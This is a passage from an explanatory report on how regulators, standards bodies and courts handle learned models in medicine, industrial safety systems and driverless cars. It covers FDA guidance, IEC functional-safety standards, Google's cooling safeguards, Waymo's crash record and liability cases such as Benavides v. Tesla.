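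Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, urgency counted against software under the third condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved urgency to the fourth condition without defining which decisions are time-critical. The FDA's examples partly clarify this. The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events, but the same software is a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

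### A sepsis alert and a language model

Here is how the four conditions might apply to a sepsis alert and to a language model that reads a doctor's notes and suggests diagnoses:

| Condition | Sepsis alert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Depends on the data; frequent readings of pulse and oxygen count as a signal pattern | Met if it reads only text |
| Medical information | Met for ordinary test results | Met for notes and published guidelines |
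| Supports a professional | Not met, because it gives a specific diagnostic output | Met if it offers a doctor several options |
| Basis open to review | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Doubtful |

FDA guidance lists sepsis alarms among its examples of devices. Its wording would cover even an alarm that only counted the four abnormal signs from 1991, a rule any nurse can check in seconds. Whether urgent software counts as a device depends on its use, not on whether anyone can read the model. But the guidance is not binding, and a vendor that disagrees may keep selling an alarm unless the FDA acts.

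The language model is a harder case, and Covington points out that the guidance does not specifically address AI. The vendor is supposed to describe the data behind a recommendation, but a model trained on much of the internet has no short list of studies behind each answer. The model could cite a guideline, and the doctor could check whether the guideline supports the diagnosis. This check is useful even if the model did not use the guideline to produce its answer, but it cannot reveal a diagnosis the model omitted, much as PAPNET's users could not see the cells the network had passed over.

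Whether software counts as a device may also depend on how urgent the doctor's question is. The FDA treats software as a device if it helps decide whether a patient with sudden weakness on one side should go to a stroke centre, but it may not do so for software that suggests causes for a three-week-old rash. A vendor can exclude emergencies from the stated use, but a doctor can still type in an urgent question. PAPNET could only rank pictures of cells, so its users had fewer ways to go beyond what the FDA had approved.

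### Agreeing on changes in advance

Approving a model based on its test results works only if patients get the model that the company tested. A company that significantly changes an approved device must normally apply to the FDA again, and the FDA record for PAPNET lists three supplements to the original approval. If a company retrains its model every few months, applying each time could delay improvements, but not applying would leave patients with a model that no regulator had assessed.

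In December 2022, Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. Under the agency's December 2024 guidance, the plan lists the changes the company intends to make, describes how it will make and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

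For example, a company might plan to refit a sepsis model every quarter on recent patients. It may release a new version only if it finds at least 80% of sepsis cases at each of three hospitals and at least 20% of its alerts are correct. If the next version finds 84% of cases overall but only 74% at one hospital, the company must keep the old version, even though the new one is better on average. To use the model on children, whom the plan does not cover, the company has to apply again.

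When the FDA approves a plan for updating a model, it is approving a procedure for producing models, much as a bank's validator does when a network changes every week. If the plan lets the company test as many versions as it likes, a substandard one will probably pass eventually. If the standard is finding 80% of cases, for example, a version that really finds 78% has nearly one chance in five of passing a test with 400 cases. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require new test patients for each one.

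### The end of model cards in health records

Since January 2025, American hospitals have had another way to learn about predictive tools. Developers must now give users 31 facts about each tool they supply, covering who built and funded it, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels. Hospitals could have learned from an accurate card that the first Epic Sepsis Model was trained on billing codes. The requirement comes from a rule finalised in late 2023 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that certifies medical record software. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified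 health records.

ONC has now repealed the requirement. It first proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria and remove the model cards from another, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the final rule, published on 28 October 2026, drops only 14 criteria but still ends the model cards and the duty to manage the tools' risks. Both requirements remain in force until 28 December. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's documentation duties for high-risk systems.

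ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule already deal with algorithm safety. A large majority of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. This is the better argument, because someone comparing two sepsis models before a purchase, unlike a nurse responding to an alert, has time to read 31 facts about each.

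The FDA is also a poor substitute for the cards when the Cures Act exempts a tool from FDA review. Congress based the exemption on the assumption that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, but ONC justified the repeal partly by saying that doctors rarely look at this kind of information. If ONC is right, the fourth condition protects patients less than Congress intended. Vendors that want the exemption still have a reason to describe their data and tests, but they will no longer have to use a standard form that lets buyers compare tools.

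Nonalgorithmic recommends that hospitals demand the same 31 facts in their contracts. A large hospital system can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

### Loosening supervision by stages

Regulators can also have doctors check a model's decisions after it goes into use, and reduce the checks as evidence accumulates. Suppose a state lets an AI prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the prescriptions after the AI issues them. After that, doctors check only a weekly sample.

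The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. That excludes isotretinoin capsules, which can cause severe birth defects, so most mistakes should be mild and reversible. Much of the protection comes from this limit, as it did with PAPNET, because doctors cannot establish that a model is safe from 100 patients. Even if they find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 without an error, it could be as high as about 0.6%.

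Errors that affect a small group are harder to find. Some acne creams are unsuitable during pregnancy. If 2% of patients are pregnant, the first stage will include only about two, and the AI might handle both correctly by luck. The state could learn more by having doctors test the AI on made-up cases of pregnant patients before it handles real ones.

A large number of patients is also a poor reason to relax supervision if doctors are still changing many of the AI's decisions. Medicare has been testing AI that helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the share to 84%, which means reviewers reversed more than half of the decisions in which the AI had withheld approval. The AI should not move to the next stage with a reversal rate that high.

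Doctors who check a weekly sample of the AI's prescriptions find problems slowly. Suppose the AI eventually writes 200 prescriptions a week, two of them harmful, and doctors check 20 at random. They would have about a 19% chance of seeing a harmful one in any week, so they would take about five weeks on average to find the first. By then, the AI would have issued about ten harmful prescriptions.

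## Process control and driving: limits on learned models in safety functions

Slow checks on an AI's acne prescriptions are tolerable only because each mistake affects one patient and is usually mild. A bursting pressure vessel can kill everyone nearby, so oil, gas and chemical companies separate the software that shuts a plant down from the software that runs it, and hold the shutdown software to much stricter rules. Learned models have begun to run some equipment, but engineers rarely let them decide when to shut it down. Some carmakers have gone further and handed most of the driving to learned models.

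### One vessel, two controllers

The control system on a vessel of pressurised gas, for example, might adjust the valves all day to keep the pressure near 40 bar. A separate safety system has its own sensors, controller and shutdown valve. Its only job is to close that valve if the pressure passes 50 bar, which stops more gas from flowing in. The owner loses some production, but the vessel is safe. Because the two systems share no parts, a fault that makes the control system raise the pressure should not stop the safety system from working.

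How reliable the safety system must be depends on the danger. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional safety*, a textbook chapter, gives the basic calculation:

rate of accidents = rate of demands × chance of failure on demand

A demand is an occasion when the safety system has to act. If the pressure passes 50 bar once a year and the safety system fails once in 200 demands, the vessel will become dangerously overpressurised about once in 200 years. The chance of failure, 0.005, puts this function at safety integrity level (SIL) 2. There are four levels:

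| SIL | Chance of failing when needed, if needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

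The level also governs how engineers write the software, because nobody can measure the chance of a programming mistake the way they measure wear in a valve. Lundteigen gives the example of a safety controller from the manufacturer ABB, which engineers may program in a text language for functions up to SIL 3, but only without loops. A program without loops runs through the same short list of steps every time, so a reviewer can follow all of it.

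Before the 1980s, electromechanical relays controlled safety shutdowns, and anyone could trace the wiring. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers objected that software was harder to follow, that its faults could stay hidden for years and that people could change it too easily. In 1998, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) responded with IEC 61508, a standard that allowed software in safety systems if its developers specified, restricted and checked it at every step. Those steps made software nearly as easy to review as relays, but developers cannot apply most of them to the weights of a neural network.

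### What IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 advise on AI

Manufacturers use IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010, for safety equipment of all kinds. Plant owners and the engineering firms that build for them use a companion standard, IEC 61511.

In its table of software design techniques, IEC 61508 lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2 to 4 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. This entry is the basis for broader readings of the standard, which engineers often treat as a ban on AI. Lundteigen reads it as not permitting AI, and *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, says AI is not recommended above SIL 1.

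According to another part of the standard, which describes the technique, AI could help to forecast and correct faults and to support maintenance and supervision because "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications". That describes earlier rule-based expert systems better than a network fitted to data. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that the entry concerns AI that reacts to faults in a running control system, which would make the system unpredictable. They argue that AI included in the control system from the start is a feature, not a reaction to a fault. Braband works for the train maker Siemens Mobility and Schäbe for the certification company TÜV Rheinland, so both know how assessors apply the standard.

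They are right about the wording, since the entry covers fault correction and doesn't mention other uses. A company may still use a technique that is "not recommended", but it has to write down its reasons. Omron's *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended* explains this for the hardware part of the standard.

Even under the narrow reading, a neural network operating the shutdown valve would struggle to meet other requirements that Lundteigen identifies. Safety software needs a correct specification, but a network's specification is only implicit in its training data. The software must be free of design faults, but nobody can review a network's weights as they would review code. It must also be predictable and simple enough to understand. Two experts from the German accident insurers' safety institute wrote in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of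 functional safety* that IEC 61508 contains no usable information on AI. This gap is a bigger obstacle than the table entry, because a company can justify ignoring one recommendation but has no accepted way to show that its network meets the other requirements.

IEC 61511 restricts AI in broader terms but for less equipment. The restriction applies when a plant owner wants to use an ordinary industrial controller, one not built for safety, in a safety system. *Artificial Intelligence in Safety Systems is Coming*, an article by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, lists as one condition that "the system does not use artificial intelligence or dynamic reconfiguration". This covers any use of AI, including fault correction. Controllers built specially for safety are exempt from this condition, but their makers normally certify them to IEC 61508. Kenexis adds that ISA 84, an American forerunner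 from 1996, excluded AI as a way of achieving safety.

Railway engineers have had a similar argument about what an AI entry in their software standard covers. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* describes a planned amendment that would clarify that the standard's table applies mainly to the design of safety functions and not strictly to the tools engineers use to develop them.

### Why failure-free tests are not enough

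If nobody can inspect a network, a company might hope to prove it safe by testing. Suppose a function fails with probability p each time it has to act. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, that chance must be 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

To show that the vessel's safety function fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, the highest rate SIL 2 allows, engineers would need about 300 demands without a failure. SIL 3 would require about 3,000 and SIL 4 about 30,000. The plant produces about one demand a year. Engineers can stage more on a test rig or in simulation, but staged demands count only if they resemble the ones the plant will produce. A rare event that nobody thought of will be missing from both the tests and the training data.

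The requirement is harder to meet for functions that operate continuously. To demonstrate SIL 4, a function must run for 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, which would take about 34,000 years on one machine or 34 years on a thousand identical machines. Braband and Schäbe cite the same figure for SIL 4, and 3 million hours for SIL 1, which the formula gives for the strict end of that level. They note that companies find it hard to collect so many hours.

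A single failure raises the requirement from about 3/p to about 4.7/p, so the vessel's 300 demands become 474. If the company retrains the network, it has a new model and must start counting again, unless it can show that the change doesn't matter.

Conventional safety systems avoid this problem because engineers can build the evidence for a whole system from data on its parts. They know from many plants how often a type of valve sticks. If two valves each fail once in 100 demands, and for unrelated reasons, both fail together only once in 10,000. But the failures of two networks trained on the same data are related. If half of one network's failures coincide with the other's, both fail together once in 200 demands, so adding the second network has only halved the failure rate. Using different teams, data and designs would help, but someone would still have to measure how often the networks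 fail together, which takes more tests.

Braband and Schäbe suggest treating a network's errors like random hardware failures and allotting them a share of the failures that the safety level allows. Suppose the vessel's safety function may fail 10 times in 1,000 demands, and its sensors and valve account for six of those. That leaves four for the network, and the company needs about 750 failure-free trials to show that the network stays within that limit. Braband and Schäbe would also require the company to disclose the model to an assessor. But statistical evidence for safety software is controversial, as Ladkin (2024) notes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, and the methods in IEC 61508 can't handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse.

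### A checked layer around the model

Engineers can avoid most of these tests by keeping the learned model out of the safety function. The model outputs a proposed setting, a short conventional program checks it against fixed limits, and control returns to the old rules if anything goes wrong. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC describe this arrangement in technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the same text as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

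Here is how it might work in an invented server hall cooled by chilled water:

1. To save energy, the model proposes supplying water at 16°C.
2. The checking program allows only 7 to 14°C, so it sends 14°C to the chillers.
3. A monitor watches the temperature of the hall and checks that the sensors are working.
4. If the hall gets too warm, the monitor switches the model off and the old rules supply water at 8°C.

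The monitor has to act before the hall reaches its limit, because cold water takes time to cool it. Suppose the servers must stay below 27°C, the hall can warm by at most half a degree a minute, and the old rules need four minutes to stop the rise. The monitor must switch to the old rules at 25°C or below, since 25 + 4 × 0.5 = 27. To choose that number, an engineer needs to know how fast the hall can warm and how well the old rules cool it, but nothing about the model. The checking program is a few readable lines, and a tester can try it just inside and just outside each limit.

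If the limits are very tight, the model can do little except follow them, and the company gains nothing from having it. The layer also prevents only the harms that someone wrote a limit for. A model that switched the pumps on and off all day could wear them out without breaking a temperature limit.

A learned controller can also raise the risk of an accident without any change to the safety system. The safety system on the vessel described earlier fails once in 200 demands. If a learned controller saves money by running the vessel closer to 50 bar, and the pressure then passes the limit four times a year instead of once, the owner can expect dangerous overpressure every 50 years instead of every 200.

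Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), in *AI and Functional safety*, propose that a person should supervise the model, with separate software to watch for changes in the data and tell that person when the model needs retraining. A person can reasonably decide when to retrain, but an automatic switch is safer for a hall that can overheat in minutes.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Google used such a layer to let neural networks control the cooling of its data centres, though at first the networks only recommended settings. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes networks that learned from past sensor readings how settings affect energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could discard recommendations likely to break the operating limits. In a live test, following the recommendations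 cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

Two years later, the company let the networks control the cooling directly. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) explain the safeguards in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and looks for the settings that should use the least energy. It discards settings whose effects it predicts with low confidence and checks the rest against limits that the operators wrote. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings again before applying them. Operators can switch from AI control back to the old rules at any time.

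Google reported savings of 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. It had restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. The difference between 40% and 30% does not measure the savings given up, because the two figures come from different tests.

All these figures are Google's own, and the 30% compares the system with past performance, so changes in weather or computing load may explain part of it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports smaller savings, of about 9% and 13%, from a related method that Google and the building-equipment company Trane tried at two other facilities. Savings of that size are still worthwhile, and the safeguards reduce the risk of trying the method.

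Google was well placed to do this. The old rules cooled the servers safely but inefficiently, so the company could return to them at any time. If the new system had failed anyway, Google would have borne most of the cost itself, much as card issuers bear the cost of missed fraud.

### TR 5469 and its unfinished successor

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how close they come to the safety function:

| Usage level | Where the AI is | Example |
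|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, able to make decisions | A network that orders a shutdown |
| A2 | In the safety system, unable to make decisions | A network that looks for faulty sensors |
| B1, B2 | Only in the tools used to develop the system | A program that helps to write safety software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it | A controller that changes how often a shutdown is needed |
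| D | Outside and fully separated | An energy forecast on its own computer |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, which can include a simple formula whose weights an engineer set by hand. Class II needs extra methods that already exist, such as more testing or a limiting layer. No known method yet reduces the risk of Class III enough, so the report offers no way to use it except at level D. At every level except D, the model must finish learning before it goes into use.

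A company can't look up which class its network belongs to. It has to argue that its methods are good enough for Class II, and an assessor has to judge the argument, because the published report defines the classes by whether existing standards are sufficient. The German experts in KAN's article criticised this definition when it appeared in a 2022 draft. They said it ignored the features of the technology and relied on existing standards, although the report was being written because suitable standards were lacking. They also said the usage levels ignored how much harm the equipment could do.

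Explanation tools can help engineers find faults, but under TR 5469, an explanation drawn from the middle layers of a network cannot by itself justify a claim that the network is safe, because unexplained processes in other layers may invalidate it.

Ladkin objects that the report doesn't fit controllers that keep adapting. The report describes a model that holds knowledge and a conventional program that queries it to make, for example, a prediction. In the early 2000s, NASA flew an F-15 with a neural network that changed the commands to the aircraft's controls, so that a pilot could still fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. Ladkin shows that the F-15 system's design doesn't match the report's description. NASA limited the danger by keeping a pilot on board and flying over nearly empty desert.

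TR 5469 is guidance and contains no requirements. ISO and the IEC are writing a fuller document, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. They registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024. The guidance part also covers conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Comments on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026, and the finished document does not appear to have been published by early December.

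The IEC registered a final draft of the software part of the new edition of IEC 61508 on 1 June 2026. A draft of the general part, described in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, applies to Class I software, but to Class II software only when combined with TS 22440. If the new edition comes out before TS 22440, makers of Class II systems will have to wait for TS 22440 before they can use the new edition.

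Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the pressure on engineers in an email to colleagues (*ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, 2025). He wrote that after an accident today, people would ask why he had risked using AI, but that one day they might ask why he hadn't used it.

### Driving without a shutdown valve

Closing the valve makes the vessel safe, but a car has no action that is always safe. Braking hard for a pedestrian is usually right, but stopping in the fast lane of a freeway can cause a fatal crash.

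A limiting layer is also harder to write for a car. A thermometer is enough to check a rule like "keep the water below 14°C", but checking "do not hit a person" requires software that recognises people, and Kenexis notes that this software is itself a learned model. Engineers can still limit speed or add a separate radar that brakes for large objects, though such layers catch only some of the dangers.

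Uber removed one of these layers from its test cars by disabling the Volvos' own automatic brakes in favour of its software. In March 2018, one of the cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Ladkin recounts that the software had detected her but kept changing its classification of her during the last five seconds. It braked only a fraction of a second before the collision.

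A fallback can also cause harm itself. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is often the safest thing to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Tesla's earlier driving software used neural networks to recognise the surroundings and hand-written code to make many of the driving decisions. Version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code for city streets with a single network trained on millions of video clips, according to Tesla's release notes.

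Hand-written code is easier to correct than a learned model when a regulator wants one behavior changed. In 2022 Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars whose software let them roll slowly through some stop signs, and disabled the feature with an update. A network that learns from human drivers may also roll through stop signs, because many people don't stop fully. To prevent this, engineers have to change the training examples or add a rule outside the network, and then check whether the change has affected how the car drives in other situations.

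Tesla's fallback has mostly been the driver, who must watch the road and take over when necessary. Ladkin describes at least two fatal crashes in which an earlier Tesla system failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver didn't react, and a jury has since held Tesla partly liable for a similar crash. Unlike a data centre's old rules, which can take over at any moment, a driver who has had nothing to do for an hour may not be ready.

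### Crash reports, recalls and permits

The United States does not approve driving software before sale. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and airbags but not how well a learned model drives in traffic. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees driving software mainly after the cars are on the road. Since 2021 it has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. If it finds a safety defect, it can press the company to recall the cars, which for software usually means sending an update.

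NHTSA can do all this without reading a network's weights, but the agency may not learn of a fault until someone is hurt. Every car with the same software shares the fault, so the fault can cause crashes in several cities before the company finds a fix, although one update can then correct the whole fleet.

States can act earlier through permits. California requires a permit to test or operate driverless cars, and can use it to restrict where, when and how fast they drive. The FDA similarly approved PAPNET only for rechecking smears. A company can start under limited conditions and expand, much as regulators might relax a doctor's checks on an AI in stages. California can also take a permit away. It suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the San Francisco crash and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging.

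### Waymo's safety record

Alphabet's Waymo runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, which provided more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

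Luck can't explain a gap of 82%. If comparable drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, for example, they would have had 1,080 over that distance, while Waymo would have had about 194. The choice of comparison is a bigger source of doubt. Waymo decides which human drivers count as comparable, has to estimate how many minor injuries people never report to the police, and has a strong commercial interest in a good result. But it must report its crashes to NHTSA, so it cannot easily hide many of them. Even if the true human rate were only half of Waymo's estimate, Waymo's cars would still have had 64% fewer injury crashes. They probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the roads Waymo has mostly used.

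The record provides much less evidence about deaths, which are far rarer. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The figure follows from the same 3/p formula. Waymo has almost reached that distance, but the formula no longer applies because its cars have been in fatal crashes. Waymo's software didn't cause the one in San Francisco in January 2025, in which a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles. The American average also includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and the company has changed its software many times while accumulating those miles.

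An average can also hide a specific weakness, as the pneumonia network's accuracy hid its probable error about asthma. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. The incidents would therefore not count against it in the injury comparison, although driving into a closed work zone could kill a road worker. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

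Waymo also issued two safety recalls on the same day, and one of them still had no fix on 30 November, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). California let the cars keep running on city streets, where most of the evidence in their favour comes from.

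## Liability when no one can explain the error

California could bar Waymo's cars from freeways without proving that they had injured anyone, but people who sue for compensation have to prove that a particular defendant is responsible for a particular injury. If nobody can explain why a model made a mistake, their claims may fail at several points.

In a hypothetical case, a patient with asthma arrives at a hospital with pneumonia. The hospital's triage model, a neural network, puts her chance of dying at 2%. The hospital treats anyone below 3% at home, so the doctor sends her home, and she dies three days later. Her family suspects the model, but they know only the score in her file.

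### Suing for negligence

In a negligence claim, the family must show that the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person in that position, and so caused her death. In American and English courts, they must show that this is more likely than not. Doctors and hospitals plainly owe their patients a duty, so the dispute is mostly about breach and causation.

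A court decides whether the doctor was careless by asking what other competent doctors would have done. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the family can argue that a competent doctor would have distrusted such a low score. Their case would be much weaker if the danger were less familiar. The model's opacity helps the doctor's defence, because the doctor couldn't see that asthma had lowered the score. Following a tool that the hospital told staff to use also usually looks reasonable.

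The hospital normally has to pay for the negligence of doctors it employs. The family could also accuse the hospital itself of carelessness, for instance for never testing the model on its own patients. The hospital might reply that many other hospitals don't either, but common practice is not always a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios that could have picked up the forecast, even though most owners did not supply radios.

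To win a claim against the developer, the family has to show that the developer was careless in building, testing or describing the model, and most of that evidence is in the developer's own files. Researchers have published the asthma error, so the family can argue that a careful developer would have looked for it. If nobody had described the error before, the family would have to name a test that the developer should have run even without knowing what error to look for.

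### Defects in a model that is sometimes wrong

Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay if its product was defective and the defect caused the injury, even if the manufacturer was careful. Of 1,000 patients to whom a triage model gives a 2% risk of death, about 20 will die even if the model is accurate, so a single death doesn't show that the model is defective. The family would need to show that asthmatics with that score die much more often than 2% of the time, but they know of only one case.

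Florida's courts use two tests for a defective design. A product fails the consumer-expectation test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and not using that design made the product unreasonably dangerous. A readable model with an edited asthma term could be such an alternative if it is about as accurate as the network. A developer that followed Cynthia Rudin's advice and measured how well a readable model performs would therefore have evidence that could help either side.

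US law has not settled when software counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Newer lawsuits in the state concern ChatGPT's role in a mass shooting on a campus, according to Law360's *Florida Cases To Watch In The 2nd Half Of 2026*. FDA approval can shield a developer from liability. Under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the kind of full approval that PAPNET received blocks most claims under state law, but the easier route that most medical AI takes gives much less protection.

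### Proving that the model caused the death

The family must prove both that better advice would have led the doctor to admit the patient and that admission would have saved her.

An expert could test the advice by rerunning the model with the asthma box unticked. If the score rises from 2% to 4%, asthma changed the recommendation, and nobody has to explain the weights. But the test requires the exact version the hospital used that day, so the family can't run it if the hospital has since refitted the model and kept no copy.

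Whether admission would have saved her is a question about risk. If a patient's chance of dying is r₀ in hospital and r₁ at home, the chance that a death at home was due to being sent home is

(r₁ − r₀) / r₁

The probability that sending a patient home caused the death exceeds one half only if going home more than doubles the risk of dying. In the invented pneumonia figures used earlier, 6% of asthmatics died with usual care and 20% would have died at home. The probability is therefore 14/20, or 70%, so the family can win on causation. For patients without asthma, the risks were 11% and 13%, so the probability is only 15%. If a model wrongly sent home 1,000 of those patients, 130 would die, 20 of them because of the model, and all 130 families would lose on the statistics alone. French courts and some American ones may reduce this problem by awarding part of the damages for a lost chance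 of survival.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In the leading American case about a driving system, the plaintiffs won without explaining the software. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot controlling the steering. He pressed the accelerator to go 62 miles an hour, above the 45 that Autopilot allowed on that road, then dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The SUV struck the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

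The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, could not say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brakes or the brakes had failed on their own. The plaintiffs called the relationship between the systems "opaque" because complex algorithms controlled it.

Judge Beth Bloom's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, let the case go to trial anyway. The plaintiffs' experts had also criticised design choices that anyone can understand. Tesla's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let drivers use it elsewhere. In three months, the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for inattention, and he often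 parked briefly and turned it back on. The experts said this design made drivers complacent. Under Florida law, a defect only had to be a substantial factor in the crash, and McGee's own carelessness did not rule that out.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was 42.6 million dollars, and that the jury added 200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise legal group, argues in a brief supporting Tesla that Autopilot met industry standards, that the driver bore most of the blame, and that punitive damages should not exceed the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also filed a brief, asking the court to throw out the verdict. The case was still pending in August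 2026, according to the Chamber's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

The plaintiffs nearly went to trial without their best evidence, a record of what the car's cameras detected, which the car had sent to Tesla moments after the crash. Tesla said for years that it did not have this record. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) describes how a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's computer in 2024, along with proof that Tesla had received it. The record showed that the car detected the SUV from about 170 feet away, less than two seconds before impact at that speed. Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but made the company pay for its recovery.

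A plaintiff without experts has little chance. Robyn Wilson-Wolf said that her Tesla's touchscreen went black before she crashed on an icy New York road in 2022. Insurance Journal reports that a federal judge dismissed her case in January 2026 because she had only her own testimony and ordinary jurors cannot judge how complex software affects a car. Florida's courts are more generous to plaintiffs when a product plainly malfunctions. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an appeals court there upheld a $103 million award against Ford over an exploding Mustang and kept a presumption that such a product was defective. That presumption would probably not help the patient's family, because the triage model gave the score its training had led it to give and so did not malfunction.

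### The EU's new rules on proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* addresses the problem of proof. It counts software as a product and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

If the patient died in an EU country and the developer released the model in 2027, the family would still have to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link. But under Article 9, once they had presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court would have to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The family could ask for death rates among asthmatics and for a rerun of the patient's case. The court could keep the evidence confidential to protect trade secrets, and could require the developer to present it in a form that is easy to understand.

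Article 10 then lets the court presume what the family can't prove:

| What the family shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The model broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | A defect |
| The model was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The causal link |
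| Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The presumption for excessive difficulty applies only if the difficulty remains after disclosure. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), people suing over an AI system don't have to explain the system's characteristics or how those make proof harder. How much the presumption helps them depends on how courts interpret "likely". German judges normally have to be fully convinced of a fact, so requiring only that it be likely would help claimants a lot. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the presumption adds little there if "likely" means the same thing.

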